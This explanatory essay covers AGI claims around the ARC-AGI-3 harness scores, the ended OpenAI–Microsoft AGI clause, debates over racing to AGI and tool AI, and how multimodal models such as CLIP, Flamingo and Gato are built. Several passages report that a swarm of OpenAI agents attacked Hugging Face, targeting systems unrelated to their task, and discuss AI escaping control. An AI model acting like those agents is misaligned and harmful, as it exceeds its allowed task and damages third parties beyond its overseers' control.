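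Astra reasons privately before it acts, but ARC Prize's Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, doesn't preserve that reasoning. The model has all the information it needs to solve the game, but it must decide what to carry forward in visible notes. A person in the same position would have to play with a notepad as their only memory of their earlier thinking.

The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses the record when it grows too long, a process called compaction. ARC Prize ran Astra on both harnesses at six reasoning-effort settings, which control how much the model reasons before acting.

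| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The effort setting strongly affects the score on the Standard harness but hardly matters on the Provider Adapter harness. More effort does not always raise the Standard score, since Astra scored twice as high with no reasoning as with a little. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* highlights the bottom row, where Astra with its reasoning switched off beat its best Standard score by 34 points. On the runs that both harnesses solved, the adapter also used 49% fewer tokens and was about 3.7 times as fast.

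OpenAI had been arguing for such a harness since the summer. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) examines the poor results of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's staff found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest part of the record once it passed 175,000 characters, so Sol was working out each game afresh at every turn. With both settings changed, its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI argues that tests should use the new settings because its customers do.

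That is a good argument for judging what Astra can do as a product. People also remember their reasoning between moves, so the adapter arguably makes the comparison with them fairer. The Standard score is better for comparing companies' models, because every model plays under the same conditions. ARC Prize also believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games on the Standard harness, without help from its maker's context management.

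Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although only Sol's figure came from the Standard harness. TNW admits that its own launch coverage made this mistake. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% to Sol's 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement.

TNW's headline overstates the opposite case. Preserving a model's reasoning helps only if the reasoning is good, and the adapter gives Astra no instructions on how to play. Sol reached only 38.3% with similar help, but the comparison is rough because OpenAI ran that test itself on the public games. Most likely, the model and the harness each contributed a good deal. Anyone who calls Astra AGI because of its 99.9% score should therefore say that they mean the model together with OpenAI's software, which is also how Burnell and colleagues recommend testing systems.

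Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize, whom OpenAI quotes on its launch page, described Astra as "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". He based this on a test of about 500 members of the public. For each level, ARC Prize took the median number of actions among the players who finished it. On the Provider Adapter harness, Astra used fewer actions than the median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to stay ahead of machines in this kind of efficiency.

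ARC Prize says that people can solve all of the games, but OpenAI estimated from the game logs that the average tester would score 48%, presumably because many testers left levels unfinished or took more actions than the median. If that is about right, even Astra's lower score may be better than the average person's. However, the estimate is OpenAI's own and may not cover the same games.

ARC Prize still says it is "not claiming that [Astra] is AGI". It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most real tasks, so Astra's scores are strong evidence that it learns unfamiliar games quickly but much weaker evidence that it could learn an unfamiliar job.

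### What the sceptics think is missing

Demis Hassabis believes AGI is close but not yet here. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* lists the problems he identified in an April interview. Models do not learn continually, because their underlying knowledge does not change during use. They lose track of information over long tasks. Their reasoning is inconsistent, so a model that solves hard mathematics may still make an elementary mistake.

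He said this before Astra's release, and the ARC-AGI-3 results are relevant to the list. Compaction and preserved reasoning help with memory inside a single long task, but they do not give the model lasting new knowledge or skills, so continual learning remains a gap. Reliability also remains a problem, at least for facts. In November, Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) reported that the best model on a test of factual recall and invented answers scored 54 on a scale from −100 to +100.

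Hassabis has quickly shortened his forecast for AGI. In December 2025 he put it five to ten years away, or 2030 at the earliest. By May 2026 he was suggesting about 2030 or possibly sooner, and he later said 2028 or 2029. His earliest date has moved up by about two years and his latest by about six. He has also acknowledged that he meant some of his urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take the technology more seriously, so his forecasts may partly be advocacy. Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, went further in October, saying that superintelligent AI could be a year to 18 months away, according to NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026).

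Ben Goertzel, who helped to popularise the term AGI, has been using Astra and told Musser that it does only what he could do himself, but faster. He thinks it lacks a creative spark. That limit would not rule out AGI under most definitions, which require less than matching Goertzel at everything he does. However, his remark covers only the work he has given it. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, objects that a truly intelligent system would not need to read the whole internet first. ARC-AGI-3 does not test this, because its efficiency measure counts actions within a game and excludes everything the model absorbed in training.

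The psychologist Gary Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage have a more concrete standard. They drew up ten very different tasks and proposed that an AI's success at eight or more would be strong evidence of generality. AGI Society reports that Marcus referred to these criteria when he answered Huang. An advantage of the list is that Marcus committed to it beforehand, so he cannot easily raise the standard later.

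Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, answered Musk with examples from the physical world. He wrote that most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours, yet no car can drive itself in all conditions, even though companies have "billions of hours of training data". He added that robots cannot come close to an eight-year-old. NDTV reports two replies from other users, that the 17-year-old has had 17 years of training and that self-driving cars already carry paying passengers. The first reply has some force, but machines also start with a great deal of training. LeCun's objection works well against Musk, because superintelligence should cover nearly every field, but it is weaker against claims of AGI, which most definitions limit to cognitive tasks.

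### Which disagreements are about facts

Some of these people could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether AGI has been reached, because they define it differently. Agüera y Arcas, for instance, disagrees with Morris's team mainly over whether a general but unreliable system should be called AGI. Whether to count physical skills, training data or the harness is also a choice about the definition, which more testing will not resolve.

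Other disagreements are about facts that further tests could establish, such as whether a model keeps a skill it learned last week, how often it makes elementary mistakes, and whether it can do a job as well as the people who do it now. Business Standard compares Astra with the definition in OpenAI's Charter, which requires both autonomy and better-than-human work. Astra scored 72.6% on a computer-use test and took about 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% and 75 minutes for its predecessor. It scored 59.3% on a set of realistic office tasks and 41.4% on automating multi-step work. These are gains in autonomy, but showing that Astra outperforms people would require human scores on the same tasks.

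Tom's Hardware reported that by November Astra was two points behind Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and one behind Claude Opus 5.5 on a widely used index of general ability. If Astra is AGI, the case for calling those models AGI is as strong. Yet Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind still described AGI as an ambition that month.

### When a contract depended on AGI

*Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the contract through OpenAI's announcements and press reports. When Microsoft invested in July 2019, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" and that Microsoft would be its preferred partner for selling them. If OpenAI achieved AGI, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology. The deal gave OpenAI money for computing power while letting it keep control of AGI, the technology it most wanted to build.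 Microsoft got early access to everything short of AGI, but risked losing its rights just as the technology became most valuable. The Charter's definition of AGI was hardly precise enough to determine when those rights should end.

OpenAI and Microsoft adopted a financial threshold for AGI in 2023, The Information reported in December 2024. AGI would count as achieved only when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, including Microsoft, about $100 billion in total. This favoured Microsoft, because OpenAI could no longer end the licence just by building an impressive model and so lost much of the leverage the original clause had given it. The threshold was still open to dispute because it depended on what the systems could earn rather than what they had earned.

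In October 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Until then Microsoft would keep its exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology, including the exclusive right to offer OpenAI's models to software developers through its Azure cloud service. The panel protected Microsoft from a premature or self-serving declaration. OpenAI gave up the power to decide alone, but it gained a limit on Microsoft's rights to its confidential research methods, which would end in 2030 even if the panel had not verified AGI by then.

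In February 2026 the two companies said that the definition and the process were unchanged, but two months later they dropped the arrangement. Under the terms OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April, Microsoft has a licence to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, but it is no longer exclusive. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, up to a fixed total and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The announcement does not mention AGI. Willison inferred from the words about progress that the clause was no longer in effect, and Brockman confirmed in September that AGI was no longer a contractual trigger.

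Both companies gained certainty. Microsoft can no longer lose its licence because of a breakthrough, and it has stopped paying OpenAI a share of its own revenue, but it has lost its exclusivity. OpenAI can now sell all its products through any cloud provider and has a limit on what it owes. In exchange, it gave up the chance that reaching AGI would release it from its obligations to Microsoft.

### Who benefits from each answer

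While the clause was in force, OpenAI had a reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft had a reason to resist. Willison's history records no declaration. Brockman welcomed reporters to "the AGI era" a little over four months after the clause ended. By then the claim no longer affected Microsoft's rights, and it was good publicity for a new product. Siegler concludes that AGI has become a marketing term and that OpenAI loses nothing by using it that way. He is right that OpenAI loses nothing, though Brockman may well believe the claim.

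Huang benefits more directly because OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips, and Revell reports that another 400,000 are on the way. Musk has also invested heavily in AI, although the proof he praised came from a competitor.

The people who say "not yet" have interests too. Marcus and LeCun have built part of their public reputations on doubting the industry's claims. Hassabis co-founded a company whose stated goal is AGI, and would have little reason to concede that OpenAI reached it first. ARC Prize exists to measure the gap between AI and AGI, and is already planning its next test. But it has published both of Astra's scores, with the costs and conditions of each run, so people who disagree with its conclusion can use the same evidence.

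## Why do developers aim at AGI, and is it a good aim?

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have kept AGI as their goal while their leaders disagree about whether it has arrived. The companies usually justify the goal by what AGI could do for science, medicine and prosperity. They also stand to make a great deal of money, and some people in the industry believe AGI will be safer if a careful company or a democratic country builds it first. These reasons favor different speeds, since someone who cared only about curing diseases could wait for a safe design, while someone who feared a reckless rival would want to hurry.

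### Faster science, medicine and growth

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years and greatly speed up economic growth. The subject is personal for him because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. In an earlier essay, quoted in the blog post *Dario Amodei on powerful AI* (2024), he predicted that powerful AI would let biologists make 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10. The reasoning is that research is largely mental work, so once a system can do it as well as the best scientists, its owner can run thousands of copies day and night, and progress no longer depends on how many people have the training.

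Many AI researchers find a speed-up on this scale plausible. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts. More than half thought there was at least an even chance that technology would advance over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. But their expertise was in AI rather than drug trials or factories. Sceptics point out that even good ideas still have to go through procurement and production. For example, designing a drug faster doesn't shorten the trial if doctors need five years to see whether the drug prevents heart attacks.

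Anthony Aguirre objects that most of the benefits don't require AGI. In Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future*, he argues that powerful but narrower AI tools would let today's physicists, biologists and chemists work much faster. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is one such tool. Aguirre admits that some cures would take longer to arrive and calls this "a real cost". He thinks the delay is worth it because people can still build AGI later if the danger turns out to be small, but they may not be able to recover from building it too soon.

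But during the delay, people would die whom the cures could have saved. About 60 million people die each year. Even if AGI could prevent all of those deaths, a year's delay that lowered the chance of human extinction by one percentage point would, on average, save more lives than were lost, since 1% of eight billion people is 80 million. This calculation counts only people alive today and assumes that developers would use the extra year well. People who put the risk of extinction near zero will see only harm in waiting, while those who put it at 10% will think even a long delay worthwhile.

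### Money

A general system appeals to a company because the company can pay to train it once and then sell it to programmers, lawyers, hospitals and anyone else who does mental work. According to *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), Anthropic is preparing to go public and claims a total addressable market of $30 trillion, which is the most it could sell if every possible customer bought its products. If the figure is annual, as such figures usually are, it is about a quarter of everything the world produces in a year. No software business has ever been close to that size. The claim makes sense only if AI takes over a large share of the work people are now paid to do, which is close to OpenAI's definition of AGI.

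Anthropic's current income depends much less on AGI. Karpf notes that the company has had two profitable quarters in a row, and its customers were paying for what Claude could already do.

It is harder to say how much investment depends on the promise of AGI. xAI raised $20 billion in one funding round, Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports, and Alphabet plans to spend about ten times as much in 2026. The same data centres can serve current customers and train new models, so nobody can cleanly separate the spending on each. But investors who expect a company to replace office workers will pay far more for its shares than investors who expect it to sell office software. If they stopped believing in AGI, much of the money would probably go elsewhere.

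Profit explains why companies want AGI, but doesn't show that anyone else should. Aguirre argues that companies could also make plenty of money from smaller, more specialised systems. Karpf thinks that a few lightly regulated companies racing for customers and investors are likely to produce the worst outcomes. Amodei partly agrees, writing that commercial incentives can spur "a race to the bottom", but he says Anthropic can show that a company can build AI carefully and still succeed commercially.

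### The argument that careful developers should lead

Amodei develops this argument in a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He argues that the risk of disaster from building AI isn't fixed like the odds of a dice roll. It depends on how carefully developers train their models, how well they can look inside them, what safeguards they add, and whether they will hold a model back when something looks wrong. Several organisations can build powerful AI, so a careful one can reduce the risk by making its own models safer and by getting the others to copy it. He calls this copying a "race to the top".

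As an example of a race to the top, Amodei says that when a candidate takes a job at Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few candidates have done this, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He adds that a race to the top does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

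The argument justifies working at the frontier only if others are about to build AGI anyway, the careful developer stays careful even when that is expensive, and its example changes what its rivals do. The benefits must also outweigh the extra speed that another strong competitor brings. Amodei concedes that this last condition is a problem, because "being ahead also accelerates the field".

The first condition was easier to accept when Anthropic was small. Karpf now thinks Anthropic is winning, and the commentator Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, thinks Anthropic and OpenAI are so far ahead that others will struggle to catch up. If either company slowed down, the frontier would probably move more slowly. A company with enough influence to raise industry standards can hardly claim that its own speed makes no difference.

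People who know Anthropic well disagree about how careful it is. Amodei says that it has often given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for its mission. But Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned in September 2026, saying that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Curi, Mills and Fried (2026), in *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*, report that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly supported him. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He believes Anthropic is trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". So even if Anthropic is the most careful developer, it may not be careful enough.

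Some evidence suggests that Anthropic's example influences rivals. On 12 September Amodei committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company with access like that of employees. Sam Altman promised the same day that OpenAI would do likewise, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*. But OpenAI had its own reasons and might have accepted outside evaluators anyway. That summer a swarm of its agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Altman said that his staff had been discussing for weeks the need to slow down.

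The writer Zvi Mowshowitz makes a sharper objection in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He argues that by competing at the front, Anthropic draws other companies into a race to superintelligence as well as a race towards better practices. He also points to Amodei's admission that a company can push others towards better practices without leading, though less strongly. If so, Anthropic could get much of the benefit from second place.

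I would be a mistake to read this as a refutation of the whole argument.

It still gives a careful developer good reason to stay close to the frontier, where the developer can study the most capable models and rivals notice what it does. It gives much weaker reasons for pushing the frontier forward. But customers and investors reward the company in front, so a developer that deliberately stayed a step behind would lose some of the money that funds its research.

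### Racing against China

Governments make a similar argument. Curi and colleagues report that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in September 2026, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." In 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, to acquire AGI. Amodei wants to slow development, but he too insists that authoritarian states must not reach AGI first.

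In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) set out the assumptions behind the case for racing, which they reject. The case assumes that AGI is feasible soon and that the country that controls it will gain a decisive strategic advantage (enough superiority to dominate every rival), so a country's security depends on who gets AGI. It also assumes that at least one rival is already racing or soon will be. On these assumptions, two countries face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if neither had raced.

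They illustrate this with made-up payoffs and then change the numbers as their argument proceeds. Only the order of the numbers matters.

| Version | Both hold back | Racing alone | Holding back alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 each | 4 | 0 | 2 each |
| After adding the dangers of a race | 3 each | 4 | 0 | 1 each |
| After doubting the decisive advantage | 3 each | 3 | 0 | 1 each |

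In the first row, a country whose rival holds back gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If the rival races, it gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. Both countries therefore race and get 2 each, although they would each get 3 if both held back.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the payoff for a mutual race because they think it would make several kinds of catastrophe more likely. AI might escape control, someone might use a perfectly obedient AI to seize power, or a country that expected to lose might start a war. Aligning AI with its makers' intentions directly addresses only the first danger. A race also leaves less time for safety research, since doubling the pace of development halves the time researchers have to study each generation of models before the next one replaces it. Tests of dangerous capabilities become less useful too, because finding that a model is unsafe does little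 good if nobody is able to stop.

They assign a lower value to racing alone because a lead in AI may not bring domination. Being one generation ahead might not be enough, and a large lead would be hard to keep. They judge that no leading company can yet stop a determined state from stealing its models, and that a desperate rival might sabotage or bomb the leader's data centres. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, raises a similar doubt about Amodei's warnings, asking why a small advantage in AI models should outweigh manufacturing, energy, minerals and alliances.

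Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. With the numbers in the last row, this is true only if "dominant" means strictly better whatever the rival does. A country now gets 3 whether or not it races if its rival holds back, but it still does better by racing if its rival races. It should therefore race unless it is certain that its rival will hold back.

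Their case becomes much stronger if racing alone is even slightly worse than mutual restraint, which could well be true because a lone racer might lose control of its own AI. If racing alone is worth 2.5, holding back becomes the better choice once a country thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to hold back too. Two countries that trust each other enough then have no reason to race, so the situation is no longer a prisoner's dilemma.

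The argument then depends on what the rival will do, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think a country can influence this. If the United States races, China is more likely to conclude that it must race as well. They decline to say what a country should do if it is certain its rival will race regardless, because they consider such certainty unrealistic, though Bessent's remark assumes it about China.

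The public evidence does not support him very well. In 2025 Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reported that governments were investing little in frontier models, researchers were still moving between countries, and many developers were publishing their models' weights. Rendall and colleagues still found no clear sign in October 2026 that China was racing towards superintelligence. They add that Washington has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports to China, which would be unusual for a country in an all-out race. However, a secret programme would leave few public signs, and companies can race hard even when their governments do not. China has not welcomed American calls for restraint. The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper that Alberto quotes, described Amodei's plan as an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance.

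Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the danger of losing control of AI is a reason to race, because a healthy lead would let the United States give up some of it to work on safety at the critical moment. Rendall and colleagues reply that he assumes the United States would win, that China would not attack first, and that the American government would care enough about safety to slow down. I think the last assumption is the weakest.

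A government that has spent years telling voters it must stay ahead would find it hard to give up its lead when AGI seemed close.

Some strategists propose deterrence instead, with each country threatening to sabotage any rival project that came close to superintelligence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this might help for a while, but not for ever, because better chips and algorithms would eventually let developers work without huge, visible data centres. One side could also misread the other's intentions and fire missiles at a data centre. They prefer agreements that each side can verify and enforce.

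### Recruitment and prestige

Few people can build frontier models, so a company benefits from a goal that attracts them. Joanna Bryson's complaint about the term "AGI" suggests that it carried prestige early on, but there is little direct evidence that the goal itself attracts people today.

Amodei says that Anthropic has hired thousands of people and that many of them came because of its responsible practices. Mowshowitz worries that some candidates mention such practices only to fit in. For Coxon, the pursuit of superintelligence was a reason to leave.

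### Objections to AGI as a goal

Some critics think AGI would be a bad goal even without a race. In a 2025 position paper, *Stop Treating 'AGI' as the North-Star Goal of AI Research*, Borhane Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that organising a field around such a disputed idea makes it harder to choose good goals. People appear to agree on an aim while meaning different things by it. They may also treat the choice of aim as a technical matter, although it involves political and moral judgments about what AI is for. The paper recommends that researchers set specific goals, pursue several of them at once, and involve more disciplines and communities in choosing them.

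Defenders of AGI can answer that a goal may be useful before anyone has defined it exactly, and that scales like the one by Morris and colleagues make it more precise. They can also point to pretraining, which gave language models many skills that nobody had taught them individually. A field that pursued only specific goals might have taken much longer to discover this. That is a good defence of research on general methods, but it doesn't show that every company should aim for a system that matches people at everything.

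Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres are more hostile to the goal. In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), they trace the pursuit of AGI to a group of overlapping movements, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism, and trace those movements to twentieth-century eugenics. They also argue that engineers can test a product against its intended use, but a system meant to do everything has no definite use to test it against. They want developers to build systems for well-defined tasks, with safety procedures to match.

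The history is a weak argument against the goal, because an idea with ugly origins can still be worth pursuing, and many developers want AGI for scientific or commercial reasons unrelated to those movements. The objection about testing is much harder to answer. Developers do test for particular dangers, such as help with building weapons. But Amodei says the agents that attacked Hugging Face went after targets that nobody had asked them to attack and that were unrelated to their task. Testers who check only the intended uses of a general system will miss behaviour like that.

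In their 2025 essay *AGI Is Not a Milestone*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue against treating AGI as a finishing line, because no level of capability will suddenly transform the economy. Businesses take years or decades to reorganise their work around a new technology, so little would change on the day a company announced AGI. They think developers should concentrate on making AI useful and reliable in particular settings, and governments should prepare for its gradual spread.

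Amodei would probably reply that AI can transform AI research without waiting for the rest of the economy. He says progress has been drastically faster since about summer 2026, mainly because AI now helps build the next generation of AI. If he is right, some thresholds inside a laboratory could matter a great deal, especially for safety, even if hospitals and law firms take many years to change how they work, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

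### Building capable tools instead

Of these critics, Aguirre offers the most detailed alternative. He thinks the greatest danger comes from systems that are highly autonomous, highly general and highly capable at once, so he wants developers to avoid that combination and build what he calls tool AI. For example, AlphaGo is extremely capable but plays only one game, and a small language model is general but not very capable or autonomous. Systems with two of the three properties can do more than systems with one, but they need much greater care.

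Aguirre would also let developers combine several components into a larger system, provided people can monitor how the parts work together. People would make the important decisions. Wherever the system acted by itself, its developer would have to give a numerical probability of failure and justify it, as engineers do in other fields where mistakes can kill people. The best justification would be a mathematical proof, for example that a person can always switch the system off. Today such proofs work only for fairly short programs and simple properties, and Aguirre calls the plan to extend them to AI itself "very ambitious".

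He accepts that tools could still help people make weapons, run scams or manipulate voters, and that they would still displace many workers. He considers these problems "probably manageable" as long as the tools remain about as powerful as the best systems of 2025, when he published the essay.

That condition has already become difficult to meet. Developers now sell general, capable agents that work by themselves for long periods, and customers pay for them because the agents need little supervision. A company that adopted Aguirre's plan today would have to make its products less independent, and rivals that did not could take its customers. Similarly, Amodei considers a halt infeasible because he expects authoritarian states to carry on. Aguirre's plan therefore depends on a way to make competitors accept the same limit, as well as on better engineering.

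## How are multimodal general systems built?

Multimodal models take in or produce more than one kind of data. Companies now sell agents that can operate a computer from pictures of its screen, and related models can follow a video, hold a spoken conversation or move a robot arm. Nearly all multimodal models use a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's chatbots. A transformer works on a sequence of tokens and represents each one as a vector, which is a list of numbers. In every layer, a step called attention updates each vector using information from the others. The vectors do not have to come from words, so a transformer can handle pictures if the developer has a way to turn them into vectors of the right length and trains the network enough to make use of them.

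### Pictures, sound and movement as tokens

Until about 2020, most image recognition relied on convolutional networks, which slide small filters across a picture. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) showed that a plain transformer could classify images very well if it received each image as a sequence of small square patches.

A colour picture 224 pixels wide and 224 pixels high can be cut into 14 rows of 14 patches, or 196 in all, each 16 by 16 pixels. Every pixel has a value for red, green and blue, so each patch contains 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers. The model multiplies these numbers by a table of learned weights to get one vector per patch, then adds a second vector that marks the patch's position. The transformer receives the results as 196 tokens, about as many as in a long paragraph of text. Smaller patches preserve more detail but require more computation.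 Patches of 8 by 8 pixels would give 784 tokens, and because attention compares every token with every other, the number of comparisons would rise sixteenfold.

These vectors can take any value, which works well for reading a picture. Generating one is harder because a language model produces output by choosing the next token from a fixed vocabulary. Developers therefore often train a separate tokeniser with a codebook, a numbered list of perhaps 8,192 standard vectors. The tokeniser replaces each piece of the picture with the number of the closest entry, and a decoder turns the numbers back into pixels. This process loses some detail, especially in small print.

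A microphone records air pressure thousands of times a second, too often for each reading to have its own token. Many systems first compute a spectrogram, a chart of how much energy the sound has at each pitch over time, and cut it into short slices. Whisper, a speech recogniser that OpenAI released in 2022, turns 30 seconds of sound into 1,500 vectors. A model can produce sound by choosing from a codebook of short sound fragments.

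Video uses the most tokens. At 196 tokens a frame, a minute of video at 30 frames a second would need 352,800 tokens, so developers compress frames and skip most of them. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-Omni can take in 256,000 tokens at once. According to The Decoder's *Qwen3.5-Omni learned to write code from spoken instructions and video*, that is enough for more than ten hours of audio, or for over 400 seconds of video at one frame a second. The model therefore uses at most about seven tokens for a second of sound and 640 for a frame of video. One frame a second is enough to follow a cooking lesson, but a ball can easily cross a net between frames.

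Developers turn robot movements into tokens by rounding them. Suppose one command can move a gripper up to 10 centimetres left or right. The developer divides that range into 256 equal steps, each a little under a millimetre wide, and numbers them from the far left. A move of 2.5 centimetres to the right is then step 160. A full command for a simple arm takes about eight of these numbers, which cover position, rotation, the grip and whether to stop.

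### Matching pictures with captions

A model has to learn that a patch of brown fur is related to the word "dog", because tokens alone do not contain that connection. CLIP, which Alec Radford and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2021, learned such connections from 400 million pictures and the text that accompanied them online. It has two networks, one for pictures and one for text, and each turns its input into a single vector. Its training method, called contrastive learning, moves the vectors of a picture and its own caption closer together and moves mismatched vectors apart.

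CLIP processes many pairs at once, in a batch, and the number that training tries to reduce is:

Loss = (L_image + L_text) / 2

L_image = −(1/N) × Σᵢ log( exp(sᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ/τ) )

N is the number of pairs in the batch, and sᵢⱼ is the similarity between picture i and caption j, on a scale from −1 to 1. The temperature, τ, is a learned number that controls how much small differences in similarity count. The fraction is the probability CLIP assigns to the right caption for picture i. L_text is the same calculation with the roles reversed, so it measures how well CLIP picks the right picture for each caption.

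Here is a batch of three pairs, with τ = 0.1 and the similarities already divided by τ.

| Picture | "a dog" | "a red car" | "a birthday cake" | Probability of right caption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.91 |
| Car | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0.84 |
| Cake | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0.47 |

For the dog, exp(4) is 54.6 and exp(1) is 2.7, so the probability is 54.6 / (54.6 + 2.7 + 2.7), or 0.91. The negative logarithms of the three images' probabilities are 0.09, 0.17 and 0.76, which average 0.34. The same calculation down the columns gives 0.25 for the captions. The loss is the average of the two, about 0.30, compared with 1.10 for guessing. Most of it comes from the cake, which CLIP scores as equally similar to "a dog" and to its own caption, so the next round of training will mainly correct that.

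Radford and colleagues trained CLIP on batches of 32,768 image-caption pairs, because matching a picture to its caption is harder when there are more wrong captions. Their largest vision transformer trained for 12 days on 256 graphics processors. After training, CLIP could sort pictures into categories it had not been trained on by comparing each picture with captions such as "a photo of a dog".

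CLIP's training only requires a picture to match its own caption better than the other captions in the batch. For a picture of a dog chasing a cat, the other captions will rarely include "a cat chasing a dog", so CLIP can do well without learning which animal is chasing which. It also cannot generate text. Its image encoder turned out to be most useful as a part of other systems.

### Joining an encoder to a language model

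A company with a good language model and a good image encoder can connect them without retraining either. DeepMind did this in 2022 with Flamingo, which had 80 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). DeepMind froze both networks, so that training could not alter them, and trained only about 10 billion new parameters to connect them.

Flamingo condenses the image encoder's output to 64 tokens, whatever the size of the picture. New layers inside the language model then use cross-attention, in which the text tokens draw information from the picture tokens. Each new layer multiplies its result by tanh(α), where α is a learned number that starts at zero, and adds it to the text vectors. Because tanh(0) is 0, Flamingo begins as an unchanged language model, and visual information enters only as training moves α away from zero, which protects the language model's existing skills.

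Flamingo could learn a task from a few examples in its prompt. With 32 examples or fewer, it beat the best specially trained systems on 6 of 16 benchmarks. Training took 15 days on 1,536 of Google's chips, not counting the training of the two original networks.

An adapter costs even less. It is a small network that converts the encoder's vectors into vectors that the language model can process as if they were words. The academic model LLaVA-1.5 used one in 2023, and its developers trained the model in about a day on eight processors, though they also adjusted the language model itself. Universities and small companies could now afford to build chatbots that answered questions about pictures.

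The low price depends on someone else having already paid to train the encoder and the language model. An encoder trained on captions also tends to preserve the details that captions mention. If it drops the small print on a medicine bottle, the language model cannot recover it.

### Gato, one network for 604 tasks

DeepMind tried a more radical design in the same year. *A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Żołna and colleagues, 2022) describes Gato, a single network that used the same weights for all 604 tasks it was trained on. It captioned pictures, chatted, played Atari games and stacked blocks with a real robot arm. DeepMind kept it to about 1.2 billion parameters, small even then, so that it could respond quickly enough to control the robot.

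Gato's developers turned all its training data into flat sequences of tokens. A stretch of an Atari game, for example, became the patches of a frame, then the button an expert pressed, then the patches of the next frame. Gato learned to predict the text and actions but not the images. It learned by copying experts, most of which were specialised AI systems, rather than by trial and error. To show Gato which task to do, the developers usually put part of a successful attempt at the start of the sequence. Gato then alternated between producing an action and receiving the next observation.

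Gato achieved at least half the expert's score on more than 450 of the 604 tasks, which is impressive breadth, though the standard is modest. Its conversation was often shallow or wrong, and its memory covered only 1,024 tokens, which a few frames of a game could fill. It succeeded about half the time at stacking blocks of unfamiliar shapes, almost exactly as often as a system trained only for stacking, so generality neither hurt nor helped much on that task.

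Whether learning one task made Gato better at others matters more for AGI, and the evidence on this was mixed. Earlier training helped Gato learn some new tasks from fewer examples, but training on tasks outside Atari didn't help it learn the Atari game Boxing. Nando de Freitas, one of Gato's developers, nevertheless announced on Twitter that "the game is over" and that what remained was a matter of scale.

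*RoboCat* (2023) describes DeepMind's narrower next step, a robot controller trained with Gato's procedure on 253 tasks across several simulated and real robots. To teach it a new task, people demonstrated the task 100 to 1,000 times by remote control. The developers adjusted the model using these demonstrations, let it practise by itself, and added the recordings to the training data for the next version. This loop reduced the need for human demonstrations, which are slow to collect.

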